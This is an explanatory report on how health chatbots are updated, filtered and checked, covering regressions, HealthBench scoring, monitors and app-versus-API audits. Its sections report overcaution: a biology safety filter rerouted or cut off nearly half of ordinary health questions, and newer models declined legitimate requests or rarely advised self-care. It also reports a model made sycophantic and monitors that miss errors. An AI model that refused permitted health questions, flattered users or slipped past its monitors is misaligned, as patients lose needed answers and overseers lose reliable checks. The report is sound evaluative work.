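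Search is faster and much easier to reverse. In Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*, a researcher who tested chatbots on health questions said that smaller free models with live web results could match or beat the best systems. Guan and colleagues found less benefit on questions about changed guidelines. On these, GPT-5 scored 79.7% without search, 85.3% with one set of search tools and 76.6% with another. GPT-4.1's score moved by about one point in either direction.

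Guan and colleagues describe a case in which the system found the correct guideline in a medical database. It then ran a general web search, which brought in conflicting documents and led the model to give the wrong answer. Search results can also differ between runs, so a user who repeats a question may get advice based on different pages.

New text on the open web may also be false, and a chatbot that searches the web can repeat it to users soon after it appears. As an experiment, someone published papers about an invented eye condition supposedly caused by too much screen time. The papers named a university that doesn't exist and included the line "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were describing the condition as real to people who asked about their symptoms, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*. Retraining normally takes longer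 than that, so the chatbots probably found the papers, or pages that repeated them, by searching.

### What a curated library gains, and what it lacks

Editors keep most hoaxes out of a curated library by choosing what goes into it. If each document has a date and a link to the version it replaces, the search can leave out superseded guidelines. Editors can also remove a retracted paper, if they notice the retraction.

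Chanda, Wies and colleagues built such a library for skin diseases, containing guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and describe it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026). Their system, CORA, searches the library, checks whether it has found enough evidence, and searches again if it hasn't. They tested it with five language models on questions drawn from case reports published in 2025 or later, after the models' training cut-offs. With the library, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.5%, and that of Gemma 3, a weaker model, from 37.5% to 60.2%.

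On older exam questions, GPT-5 gained only 0.3 points and Gemma 3 gained 8.6. This fits the idea that a library helps most with material a model hasn't seen. However, the older questions were multiple-choice, while the newer ones required written answers and left the models more room to improve.

The comparison also covers only questions for which CORA found enough evidence, and it found enough for 437 of the 998 newer ones (44%). For the rest, a chatbot would have to say that it found too little, search elsewhere or rely on what it learned in training. Relying on training is risky if the user can't tell which answers came from the library. Retrieval from good sources also doesn't always help, as the Penn State competition showed.

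### Citations that persuade doctors

Sources shown with an answer should help readers catch outdated advice. Chanda and colleagues tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, rather than with patients. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout in this experiment.

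The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The effect of the citations depended on whether CORA was right:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

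A citation that seemed supportive made physicians more likely to accept good advice, but it also went with giving up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The net effect was positive because CORA was usually right. With a less accurate system, or on a topic where its library was out of date, relying on citations in this way could do more harm than good.

The second row is based on only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The researchers also didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, in which case the citation didn't cause all of the difference.

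Patients might respond more strongly, because they know less and are less able to resist a wrong answer, or they might ignore the citations. Either way, a source can support an answer and still be out of date. For example, the 2024 urology guideline recommends considering sacituzumab govitecan, so a careful reader who opened it would find what the chatbot had reported. Showing the date and a notice such as "replaced in 2025" would help this reader more than another citation.

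### When the permitted source changes

Restricting a chatbot to approved sources gives whoever controls them a lot of influence over its answers. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to Legum (2026) in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*. The same day, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

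Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. She reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026) that it got some right and some wrong. One physician's questions about disputed subjects can't establish a general error rate. More importantly, she found that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

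In November 2025, the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines to suggest a possible link, contrary to the scientific evidence (TribLive, *Health Now*; Techdirt, *Clown Show*, 2025). By August 2026, officials were carrying out a presidential order on childhood vaccines, although Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence that vaccines cause autism (Seitz and Armour, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, 2026).

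A chatbot that accurately summarises the rewritten page will mislead parents, and checking the citation won't reveal the error because the answer matches the page. On this question, a model that relies on older training text might well give better advice than one that retrieves the latest official page. Developers would make the chatbot worse by treating the newest document as the most reliable.

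Official sources sometimes contradict the government that controls them. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that early analyses found America.gov generally gave evidence-based answers, even when they contradicted President Trump. On its first day, the chatbot said that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 election. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

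It was unclear whether officials had changed the chatbot's settings. The example concerns an election, but any company or government that runs a health chatbot can block questions or remove sources just as quickly. Users who are refused an answer know to look elsewhere, but nothing alerts them when a source has been rewritten. To check an answer about vaccines, a parent needs a source that the same officials don't control, such as a paediatricians' association or another country's health service.

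## What changes when a company replaces the model behind a chatbot

Free ChatGPT users got a new default model four times between March and October 2026. A new model can answer more health questions correctly than the one it replaces and still get some wrong that the old one got right. Developers call these new errors regressions. An average score can hide them because gains on other questions offset them.

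### Changes a user can't see

Besides replacing the model, a company can rewrite the chatbot's hidden instructions, give it a different search tool, make a safety filter stricter, or route questions to another model. The chat window may look the same after any of these changes.

Until December 11, 2025, ChatGPT sent some of free users' harder questions to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI then had GPT-5.2 Instant answer them by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Someone who described the same puzzling symptoms in early December and again at Christmas could have got answers from two different models.

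The name doesn't always show that the model has changed, either. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that GPT-4's answers to the same test questions had changed considerably between March and June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), "GPT-5.6 Sol" has referred since August 2026 to one version in ordinary chats and an older one in OpenAI's coding and work tools.

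Users notice changes in tone. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November, some called the loss "painful" and said its replacement was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Users are much less likely to notice that a chatbot has become worse at asking about symptoms, because each person sees only the answers to their own questions.

### Four new models in seven months

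GPT-5.3 Instant reached free users in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. GPT-5.6 Luna followed in August, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and GPT-6 Luna on October 8, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Each of the first three lasted nine to thirteen weeks.

OpenAI tests its models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric. Longer answers tend to meet more of the rubric's criteria, so OpenAI now also adjusts the scores for length. It subtracts about three points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below. The table combines results from the August update and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanied the May release.

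| Free default model | From | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench, unadjusted | Average answer, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 2,145 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | March 2026 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 1,724 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 1,922 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 53.3 | 50.7 | 1,567 |

In March, free users got a model that scored slightly worse on health questions, with or without the adjustment. GPT-5.6 Luna has the best adjusted score of the four models, but none of the later models matched GPT-5.2 Instant's unadjusted score. Luna's answers earned nearly as many points with about a quarter less text. This helps readers who would not have finished a longer answer, but not those who needed a warning that the shorter one left out.

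Luna seems to make fewer false statements than GPT-5.5 Instant. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, its answers were about 62% less likely to contain a factual error.

GPT-5.3 Instant may also have changed while it was in use. Its HealthBench answers averaged 2,140 characters when OpenAI tested it for the March release, but 1,724 by May. The average for GPT-5.2 Instant barely changed. OpenAI updated its HealthBench software between the two tests, but it also says it compares new models with the latest versions of old ones, so it may well have altered GPT-5.3 Instant without renaming it.

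Published research can't keep up with this pace. The BMJ Open audit appeared fourteen months after its tests, long enough for five or six new models to come out at the 2026 rate. Even a fast study can be out of date within days. Kopka's team in Berlin tested GPT-5.2 on January 23 and published its comparison of ChatGPT versions, discussed below, on February 25, six days before GPT-5.3 Instant came out.

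### How a better average hides new errors

Suppose a developer puts the same 1,000 health questions to an old and a new version of a model. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 920:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 850 | 50 |
| **Old version wrong** | 70 | 30 |

Average accuracy has risen by two percentage points, but 50 people who would have got a correct answer before the update would now get a wrong one. The other 70 changed answers went from wrong to right.

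McNemar's test shows whether a difference like this could be due to chance. It ignores the 880 questions on which the versions were both right or both wrong, and compares only the two kinds of change:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(70 - 50)^2}{70 + 50} \approx 3.3, \quad p \approx 0.07$$

If the two versions were equally good, each of the 120 changed answers would be as likely to have gone from wrong to right as the reverse. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would then occur about 7% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard, the developer hasn't shown that the new version is better. If only 40 answers had changed, 30 for the better and 10 for the worse, the average would have risen by the same two points, but χ² would be 10 and *p* about 0.002.

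The update might not have caused all 120 changes. When Xiao and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 the same respiratory questions twice, its advice was clinically inconsistent for 6% of them. Developers therefore need to run each question several times on both versions.

McNemar's test also treats all errors as equally serious. The 70 gains might all be corrected details about vitamins, while in five of the 50 losses the new version tells someone with a stroke or a lung clot to wait until morning. Testing the emergencies separately doesn't solve the problem, because there are too few of them. If the new version misses five emergencies that the old one caught, and catches none that the old one missed, the exact version of the test gives a *p* of about 0.06, so a developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" on emergencies. Whatever the test result, physicians need to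 read every newly wrong answer that could cause serious harm.

In *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification*, OpenAI's older o3 model suggested the right treatment for 84.0% of 106 patients with liver cancer, judged against the hospital's own specialists. With the same type of prompt, the newer GPT-5.4 did so for 72.6%, or 12 fewer patients. Even this large a difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two models were equally good.

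OpenAI compares each new model with the last on requests that its policies restrict. In a set of difficult conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.2 Instant gave an acceptable answer in 93.6% of cases, GPT-5.3 Instant in 88.4% and GPT-5.5 Instant in 87.8%. OpenAI fairly called GPT-5.5 Instant "comparable" to its predecessor, but it scored about six percentage points below GPT-5.2 Instant. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a series of small declines that add up to a larger one.

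A small change in a chatbot's average score can hide larger changes in its health advice, as the March release of GPT-5.3 Instant shows. One part of HealthBench scores answers only on criteria that several physicians agreed on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model's score on this part fell from 95.8% to 95.3%. But its score for seeking context before referring someone to care fell by 10.1 points, and its accuracy when local healthcare conditions might matter fell by 5.5. Its score for asking about important missing information rose by 4.4. OpenAI had designed the update to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and other interruptions, which may have contributed to the declines, although OpenAI doesn't give a cause.

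### Successive versions on when to see a doctor

The broadest comparison of ChatGPT versions on care-seeking advice found no overall improvement. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 models on 45 real cases from people who had described their symptoms in an online community. Each model received each case ten times through the programming interface, between January 2025 and January 2026. The models had to choose emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care, and two physicians had set the correct answers.

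Accuracy ranged from 44% for GPT-4.1 nano to 74% for o1-mini, a model from 2024. Some models in between had learned to recommend self-care, but later ones lost the ability again:

| Model, with reasoning | Tested | Correctly advised self-care | Correctly advised medical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | April 2025 | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 26% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | January 2026 | 17% | 97% |
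| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | 1% | 100% |

The last column counts any recommendation to see a professional, whether or not the urgency was right. GPT-5.2 almost never told people with minor problems to stay at home. It got 217 of 450 answers wrong, an accuracy of 52%, compared with 69% for o4-mini-high. But o4-mini-high recommended self-care in 14% of its answers to people who needed medical care, so many users would be right to prefer GPT-5.2.

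GPT-5 also failed to recognise one emergency in two of ten runs without reasoning and three of ten with it. Every other model, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, recognised it in all ten runs. This looks like a regression that OpenAI later fixed, but the set contained only two emergencies, and all five errors were on the same one.

Newer models do better in some tests. On 200 vignettes about fever in Nigerian clinics, Meta's Llama 4 Scout chose the right level of care in 59.5% of cases and the older Llama 3.3 70B in 43.0%, according to *IyàwóBench* (2026). A newer version number is weak evidence that a model judges urgency better or worse than the one it replaces.

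### When a filter sends the question elsewhere

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled any question the filter flagged. The filter was meant to stop people using the new model to develop biological weapons, but questions about illness contain many of the same words as requests about such weapons.

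Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, measured how often this happened. They took the first 500 questions alphabetically from a public collection of 3,173 common health searches and, between June 9 and 12, entered each one once in a new conversation on Claude's website. Two reviewers recorded whether a notice of the switch appeared before the answer.

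The filter sent 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%) to the older model. Fable 5 began answering the other 257, but the filter cut off 21 of those answers partway through, so only 236 questions (47.2%) got a complete answer from the model the user had chosen. The questions were selected alphabetically rather than at random, but when the researchers reweighted the results to match the full collection, the rate of switching stayed between 47% and 49%.

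Serious topics triggered the filter most often. It rerouted 32 of 36 questions about cancer, 23 of 29 about reproduction and pregnancy, and 34 of 50 about infections, but only 5 of 19 about mental health. It also rerouted 63% of questions about how severe an illness was or how it would progress, but only one of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. For example, "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" went to the older model, while Fable 5 answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" Some of the rerouting seems arbitrary. The filter rerouted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, but not the same question about high blood pressure.

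Anthropic had said that the filter would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. The study doesn't contradict that figure, which covered every use of the product, including many conversations that didn't involve biology. But the study shows that an average across all users can be a poor guide to how often the filter affects people asking about their health.

The effect on users is less clear because the researchers didn't record what Opus 4.8 wrote. Its answers may have been just as good, and 48.6% is not a refusal rate. The 21 interrupted answers are more worrying. If an answer about bleeding in pregnancy begins with the harmless causes and stops before the dangerous ones, the reader may be worse off than with no answer.

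Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team tested through the programming interface, answered 218 of the 243 questions that Fable 5's filter had rerouted. It declined 95 of the 500 questions overall, including 70 that the filter had let through.

Fable 5 refused flagged questions sent through the programming interface unless researchers had switched on a fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A study could therefore report refusals for questions that Opus 4.8 answered in Anthropic's own apps.

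The filter had changed twice by the time the study appeared in October. Anthropic suspended access on June 12 after a US government directive, then restored it on July 1 with an extra filter that flagged harmless requests more often. On August 7, it announced a narrower biology filter. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that people could use it for other purposes sooner. The company then rewrote the filter's rules to allow harmless uses, consulted experts, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

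Anthropic reports that this reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its own tests. If the same reduction applied to the study's questions, about 7% would still go to another model. Nobody has published a repeat of the study to check this. Adiniaev and colleagues argue that researchers should measure switching and interrupted answers after every update, as they do false statements. Otherwise, an update that doubled the number of blocked health questions could go unnoticed.

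### How to release an update

A careful developer tests a new model on two sets of questions before releasing it. The first set stays the same for every version, so the developer can compare the old and new models' answers to each question and find where the new model does worse. Experts write the second set after the new model's training has ended, to reduce the chance that the model scores well because it has already seen the questions.

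The fixed set has to include many questions that the old version got right. OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which users reported factual errors by earlier ones, which is a good way to check whether an update has fixed known problems. But a set of old failures can reveal few new errors, because most of the answers were already wrong. This may partly explain the results for GPT-6.2, which paying users got in November. *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026) reports that it made far fewer errors than GPT-6 Sol on the reported conversations, but about as many on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It also declined legitimate requests slightly more often.

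Before seeing any results, the developer should decide which errors would stop the release. For example, it might block the new version if it misses any emergency that the old one reliably caught. The test also needs enough emergencies to estimate the miss rate. If a model handles all of 300 varied emergencies correctly, its true miss rate on similar cases is probably below 1%. The Berlin study included only two emergencies, which is too few to support such a conclusion.

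OpenAI publishes some unfavourable results but doesn't always hold a model back because of them. In March and August, it released models that did worse than their predecessors on simulated conversations about self-harm. Both times, it said that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers and that it would keep monitoring. The simulations are deliberately difficult, so they may exaggerate the problem. But trials can easily miss a rare problem. For example, if a dangerous answer occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the company gives each version a million, a new version that doubles the rate would produce about 20 dangerous answers instead of 10, a difference that could still be due to chance. The health sections of OpenAI's system cards don't specify a score that would stop a release.

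In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and waits for results before giving it to more. OpenAI runs trials before launch and often gives new models to paying users first. But GPT-6 reached free users only a day after paying ones, too soon to learn much about rare errors. A safer schedule would depend on how many high-risk health conversations the company had reviewed rather than on the date.

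The company also needs to be able to restore the old version quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too eager to agree with users. A rollback can't correct advice that people have already followed, so after a serious error the company may need to contact the users affected.

Keeping old versions available helps users and researchers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Kopka and colleagues had to leave one model out of their comparison because OpenAI had discontinued it. Once a company fully withdraws a version, outsiders can no longer ask it new questions to check whether its replacement is better.

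The last step is to publish a record of changes. OpenAI's release notes list dates, model names and the plans affected, and its system cards give test scores. The October entry for GPT-6 describes interactive calculators and faster answers, but not how health advice changed. Anthropic tells users when Claude has switched models, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains which subjects cause a switch in its newer models.

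A more useful record would describe changes in terms that a patient or doctor could act on. For GPT-5.3 Instant, it could have read: "More likely to ask for missing information, but less likely to ask about your situation before sending you to a doctor." It would also cover changes to filters, search and routing, since any of these can alter the advice without a change of model.

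## How developers and outside researchers check health chatbots

A company can collect a new model's answers to thousands of health questions in a few hours, but physicians would need weeks to read them, so developers have language models do most of the grading. The practical way for outside researchers to test a chatbot in bulk is through its programming interface (API), which gives different answers from the app. Both kinds of check can find common faults, but published checks are far too small to rule out rare, dangerous answers.

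### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

For HealthBench, OpenAI's public test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion describes one thing an answer might do, with positive points if it is good and negative points if it is bad, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). GPT-4.1, a language model, then checks the answer against each criterion. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

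The score for one answer is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}{\sum_j \max(p_j, 0)}$$

Here *p* is the number of points for a criterion, and *m* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with negative points can lower the top of the fraction but don't count towards the bottom.

Suppose someone writes, "My left calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. Did I strain it?" The table applies an invented rubric to two answers:

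| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it could be a blood clot and needs checking today | +10 | Met | Met |
| Says to call an ambulance for chest pain or breathlessness | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Asks about earlier clots, recent surgery or pregnancy | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Explains that an ultrasound scan can show a clot | +2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends massaging the calf | −8 | Not met | Met |
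| **Score** | | **12/25 = 48%** | **12/25 = 48%** |

Answer A is safe but lacks detail. Answer B adds a vital warning but also gives advice that could dislodge a clot, and the points it gains for the warning exactly offset the points it loses for the advice. Averaging scores over 5,000 conversations makes such cases even harder to see, so a developer should also report how many answers met a criterion that carries a heavy penalty.

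An answer that only recommended massage would score −32%. HealthBench Professional, a newer test with the same kind of scoring, cuts off only the final average at zero, so very bad answers lower the average. That cut-off may explain why GPT-4o scored exactly 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations, in earlier results from OpenAI.

Adding one sentence about when to call an ambulance would raise answer A's score from 48% to 80%. That sentence would be useful, but padding can also earn points, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length.

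### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench no longer distinguishes well between the best models. OpenAI believes it is close to a "noise ceiling", the point at which differences in score come mostly from imperfect grading rather than the quality of the answers. *InclusionMed* (2026), an outside project that compares medical AI tests, ran eight models on HealthBench and left it out of its index because it distinguished the models too poorly.

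OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead. It consists of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work. Each conversation has a rubric written by physicians. The table gives length-adjusted scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected on September 22. OpenAI has released newer models since.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
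|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8 | 32.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

The five models' scores are within 2.5 points of each other on HealthBench but span almost 13 points on HealthBench Professional. The newer test deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, about half the HealthBench penalty. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the penalty lowered its score of 68.2 by about 3.5 points.

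OpenAI misconfigured the tests behind its first figures for Astra, and the wrong figures went uncorrected for 19 days. OpenAI disclosed the mistake itself. Outsiders can check for errors like this only if they can run the same test on the same version of the model.

A correct answer can lose points on this test, so Astra's score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 35% of its answers were wrong. Physicians' answers scored 43.7 when OpenAI introduced the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians had unlimited time and web access, so they are unlikely to have failed at more than half of their job. More likely, they wrote only what they thought a colleague needed, while the rubric gives points for everything another physician would have liked to see.

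The same launch results show that a model's score depends heavily on the product it runs in. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's version for medical professionals. That 11-point gap is larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and any other model compared, except Grok 4.20.

HealthBench Professional is also a test of answers to clinicians, who know which facts to include and can recognise a bad suggestion. A model could get better at discussing drug choices with a cardiologist without getting better at asking a frightened person when their headache began. None of the five tests in the *InclusionMed* index is mainly about patients and the public, so the shortage of good tests for consumer chatbots isn't specific to OpenAI.

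### OpenAI's comparison with physicians

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to those of other physicians. The company had asked doctors to reply to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared their replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in total. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the doctors' on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helping the person decide what to do. It also found the model less likely to miss a warning sign, leave out a needed referral or fail to ask for context.

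This is better evidence than a rubric score in one respect, because people judged the answers without being limited to a list of criteria. GPT-5.5 Instant was also the model free users had at the time, not a stronger one that few people could use.

The test conditions still favoured the model. As in Google's symptom study, the doctors couldn't examine the patient or ask questions before answering. OpenAI also uses physicians' feedback to define what a good answer looks like and to improve its models, and by then that feedback covered more than 700,000 example responses. GPT-5.5 Instant therefore had far more training than the doctors in producing the kind of text that physicians rate highly.

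Higher ratings don't show that a chatbot is safer than doctors. Suppose a panel prefers the chatbot's answer in 80 of 100 conversations because it is clearer and fuller, but in one of the other 20 the chatbot tells a person with meningitis to rest. The chatbot would easily be rated higher overall, but whether it does less harm depends on how often the doctors make an error that serious. A few thousand reviewed responses contain too few such errors to compare the rates.

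### What a 71% fall leaves out

OpenAI also runs automated monitors that flag possible factual problems in real health conversations. In the same June post, it reported that the share of responses with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months, a period that included the switch from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. The monitors cover billions of messages a week, so the fall is not due to chance, and it probably reflects a real improvement.

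OpenAI didn't give the rate from which it fell. The table shows what three invented starting rates would mean:

| Responses flagged before | After a 71% fall | Still flagged, per billion responses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 58 million |
| 2% | 0.58% | 5.8 million |
| 0.2% | 0.058% | 580,000 |

In the first case, ChatGPT would still have a serious problem with factual errors, while in the last it would be more accurate than any chatbot in the independent studies.

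The fall in flagged responses may also differ from the fall in errors, because the monitor can miss errors. Suppose 4% of the old model's responses contained a factual error and the monitor caught half of them, so it flagged 2% of responses. After the update, it flags 0.58%. If it still catches half of the errors, 1.16% of responses now contain one, a fall of 71%. But a better model's remaining errors may be subtler. If the monitor catches only a fifth of them, 2.9% of responses contain an error, a fall of 28%.

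Readers can easily confuse flagged responses with incorrect statements. OpenAI counted flagged responses, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* described the result as a 71% drop in the rate of incorrect health statements. A monitor for factual problems may also fail to detect omissions.

OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the two rates and the results of a physician review of a random sample of flagged and unflagged responses.

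### Automated graders and clinicians

Omissions are especially hard to grade automatically, because the grader has to know what is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, an April 2026 paper by DeLucia, Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, tested whether language models could do this. The team used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra medical training. Each model graded answers in several ways, from a three-point scale to a detailed checklist.

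The best evidence comes from MedExpert, a set of 540 chatbot answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had marked what each answer left out and how much harm the omission could do, and 34% of the answers had an omission that was more than mild. The graders could barely tell these answers from the rest, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

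Results on 1,281 HealthBench conversations were slightly better, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.66. However, the ratings of whether those answers were complete came from GPT-4.1, using the physicians' criteria, rather than from clinicians. This part of the study therefore partly measures agreement between language models.

Graders like these would save clinicians almost no work, because clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all the answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones. Showing the models some graded examples made them flag many more answers, but didn't consistently make them better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones.

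Even when a grader and the reference standard agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time and were entirely different in 30.2% of cases. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's concern was that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader's comments were that it didn't say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia that can make exercise unsafe. A company that used the grader's comments to correct the answer would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

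The grader's objection in that case seems reasonable too, and another clinician might have shared it. GPT-5 Mini also compared the reasons, so the 24.6% is an automated grader's estimate. None of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026.

GPT-4.1 has an easier task in HealthBench, because physicians have already decided what the answer should contain and the model only has to check whether it does. The study therefore doesn't show that HealthBench's scores are worthless. When DeLucia and colleagues gave their graders the physicians' HealthBench criteria, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Those figures are inflated, since GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to set the standard. But when the graders had to write their own checklists for the MedExpert questions, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51. In the cancer study by Zhang and colleagues, a grader with an expert rubric agreed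 with clinicians nearly as often as clinicians agreed with each other.

Automated checks therefore seem to depend mostly on the physicians' list to notice missing warnings. Physicians can write criteria for prepared test questions, but not for a question a user has just typed in a live conversation. A company that relies on automated monitoring alone is likely to catch false statements much better than missing warnings.

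### The Duke comparison of app and API

Outside researchers can write their own rubrics and hire their own physicians, but they lack a practical way to test the apps patients use. They can type questions into an app by hand, which is slow, or send thousands through the API, which may not give the same answers. In September 2026, a team at Duke University reported how much the app's and API's answers differed when given the same questions and using models of the same name.

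In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 50 patient questions from an online medical consultation site. The models were GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default for everyone, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model for paying users that could search the web. Between April 1 and 22, the team asked each model every question three times in the ChatGPT app and three times through the API, producing 600 answers. Each question started a new conversation, with no memory, records or personal settings, and the team matched the API's settings to the app's as closely as it could.

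On August 4 and 5, the researchers added a third condition, Health in ChatGPT, again with GPT-5.3 Instant. They selected it for all 50 questions, but it switched on for only 42. The other eight questions were all about someone else's health, so a parent asking about a child may get an ordinary ChatGPT answer without realising it.

| Average per answer | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, app | GPT-5.3, Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, app |
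|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Answers that ask for more information | 54% | 76% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| Answers that state a limit ("I can't…") | 10% | 6% | 1% | 42% | 25% |
| Clinical concepts not in the question | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

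With GPT-5.3, the app's answers were about 40% longer than the API's, easier to read and more likely to ask the user for details. With GPT-5.4, the app's answers were harder to read than the API's, and only 52% of them asked for details, compared with 77% through the API. They were still longer, but only because the app displayed a short introduction first. Without it, they averaged 380 words, compared with 425 for the API's.

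Because of this reversal, researchers can't correct API results with a fixed adjustment. A team that used the API to measure how often ChatGPT asks for missing facts would have underestimated the app's rate in one case and overestimated it in the other. The count also includes any request for details, even a closing invitation to share more after the advice is complete, so 76% here is compatible with the much lower rates in tests that required the model to ask before advising.

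GPT-5.4's sources differed even more. The team measured overlap as the number of pages both answers cite, divided by the total number of different pages they cite. If each answer cites six pages and they share one, the overlap is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Two answers to the same question through the same route had an average overlap of 17% to 18%, compared with 10.9% for an app answer and an API answer. When the team counted websites instead of pages, the overlap was 39% within the same route and 29.8% between the app and the API. An auditor who checks the citations behind an API answer is therefore mostly checking pages that an app user asking the same question would not be shown.

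Clinical content differed less. The researchers listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer mentioned but the question didn't. For GPT-5.3, these lists overlapped by 65.3% between repeated answers through the same route and by 61.5% between the app and the API. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 61.9% and 58.6%. Switching routes therefore added little to the variation that came from repeating the question. The levels of care that the answers named, from self-care to calling 911, did not differ by a statistically significant amount between routes.

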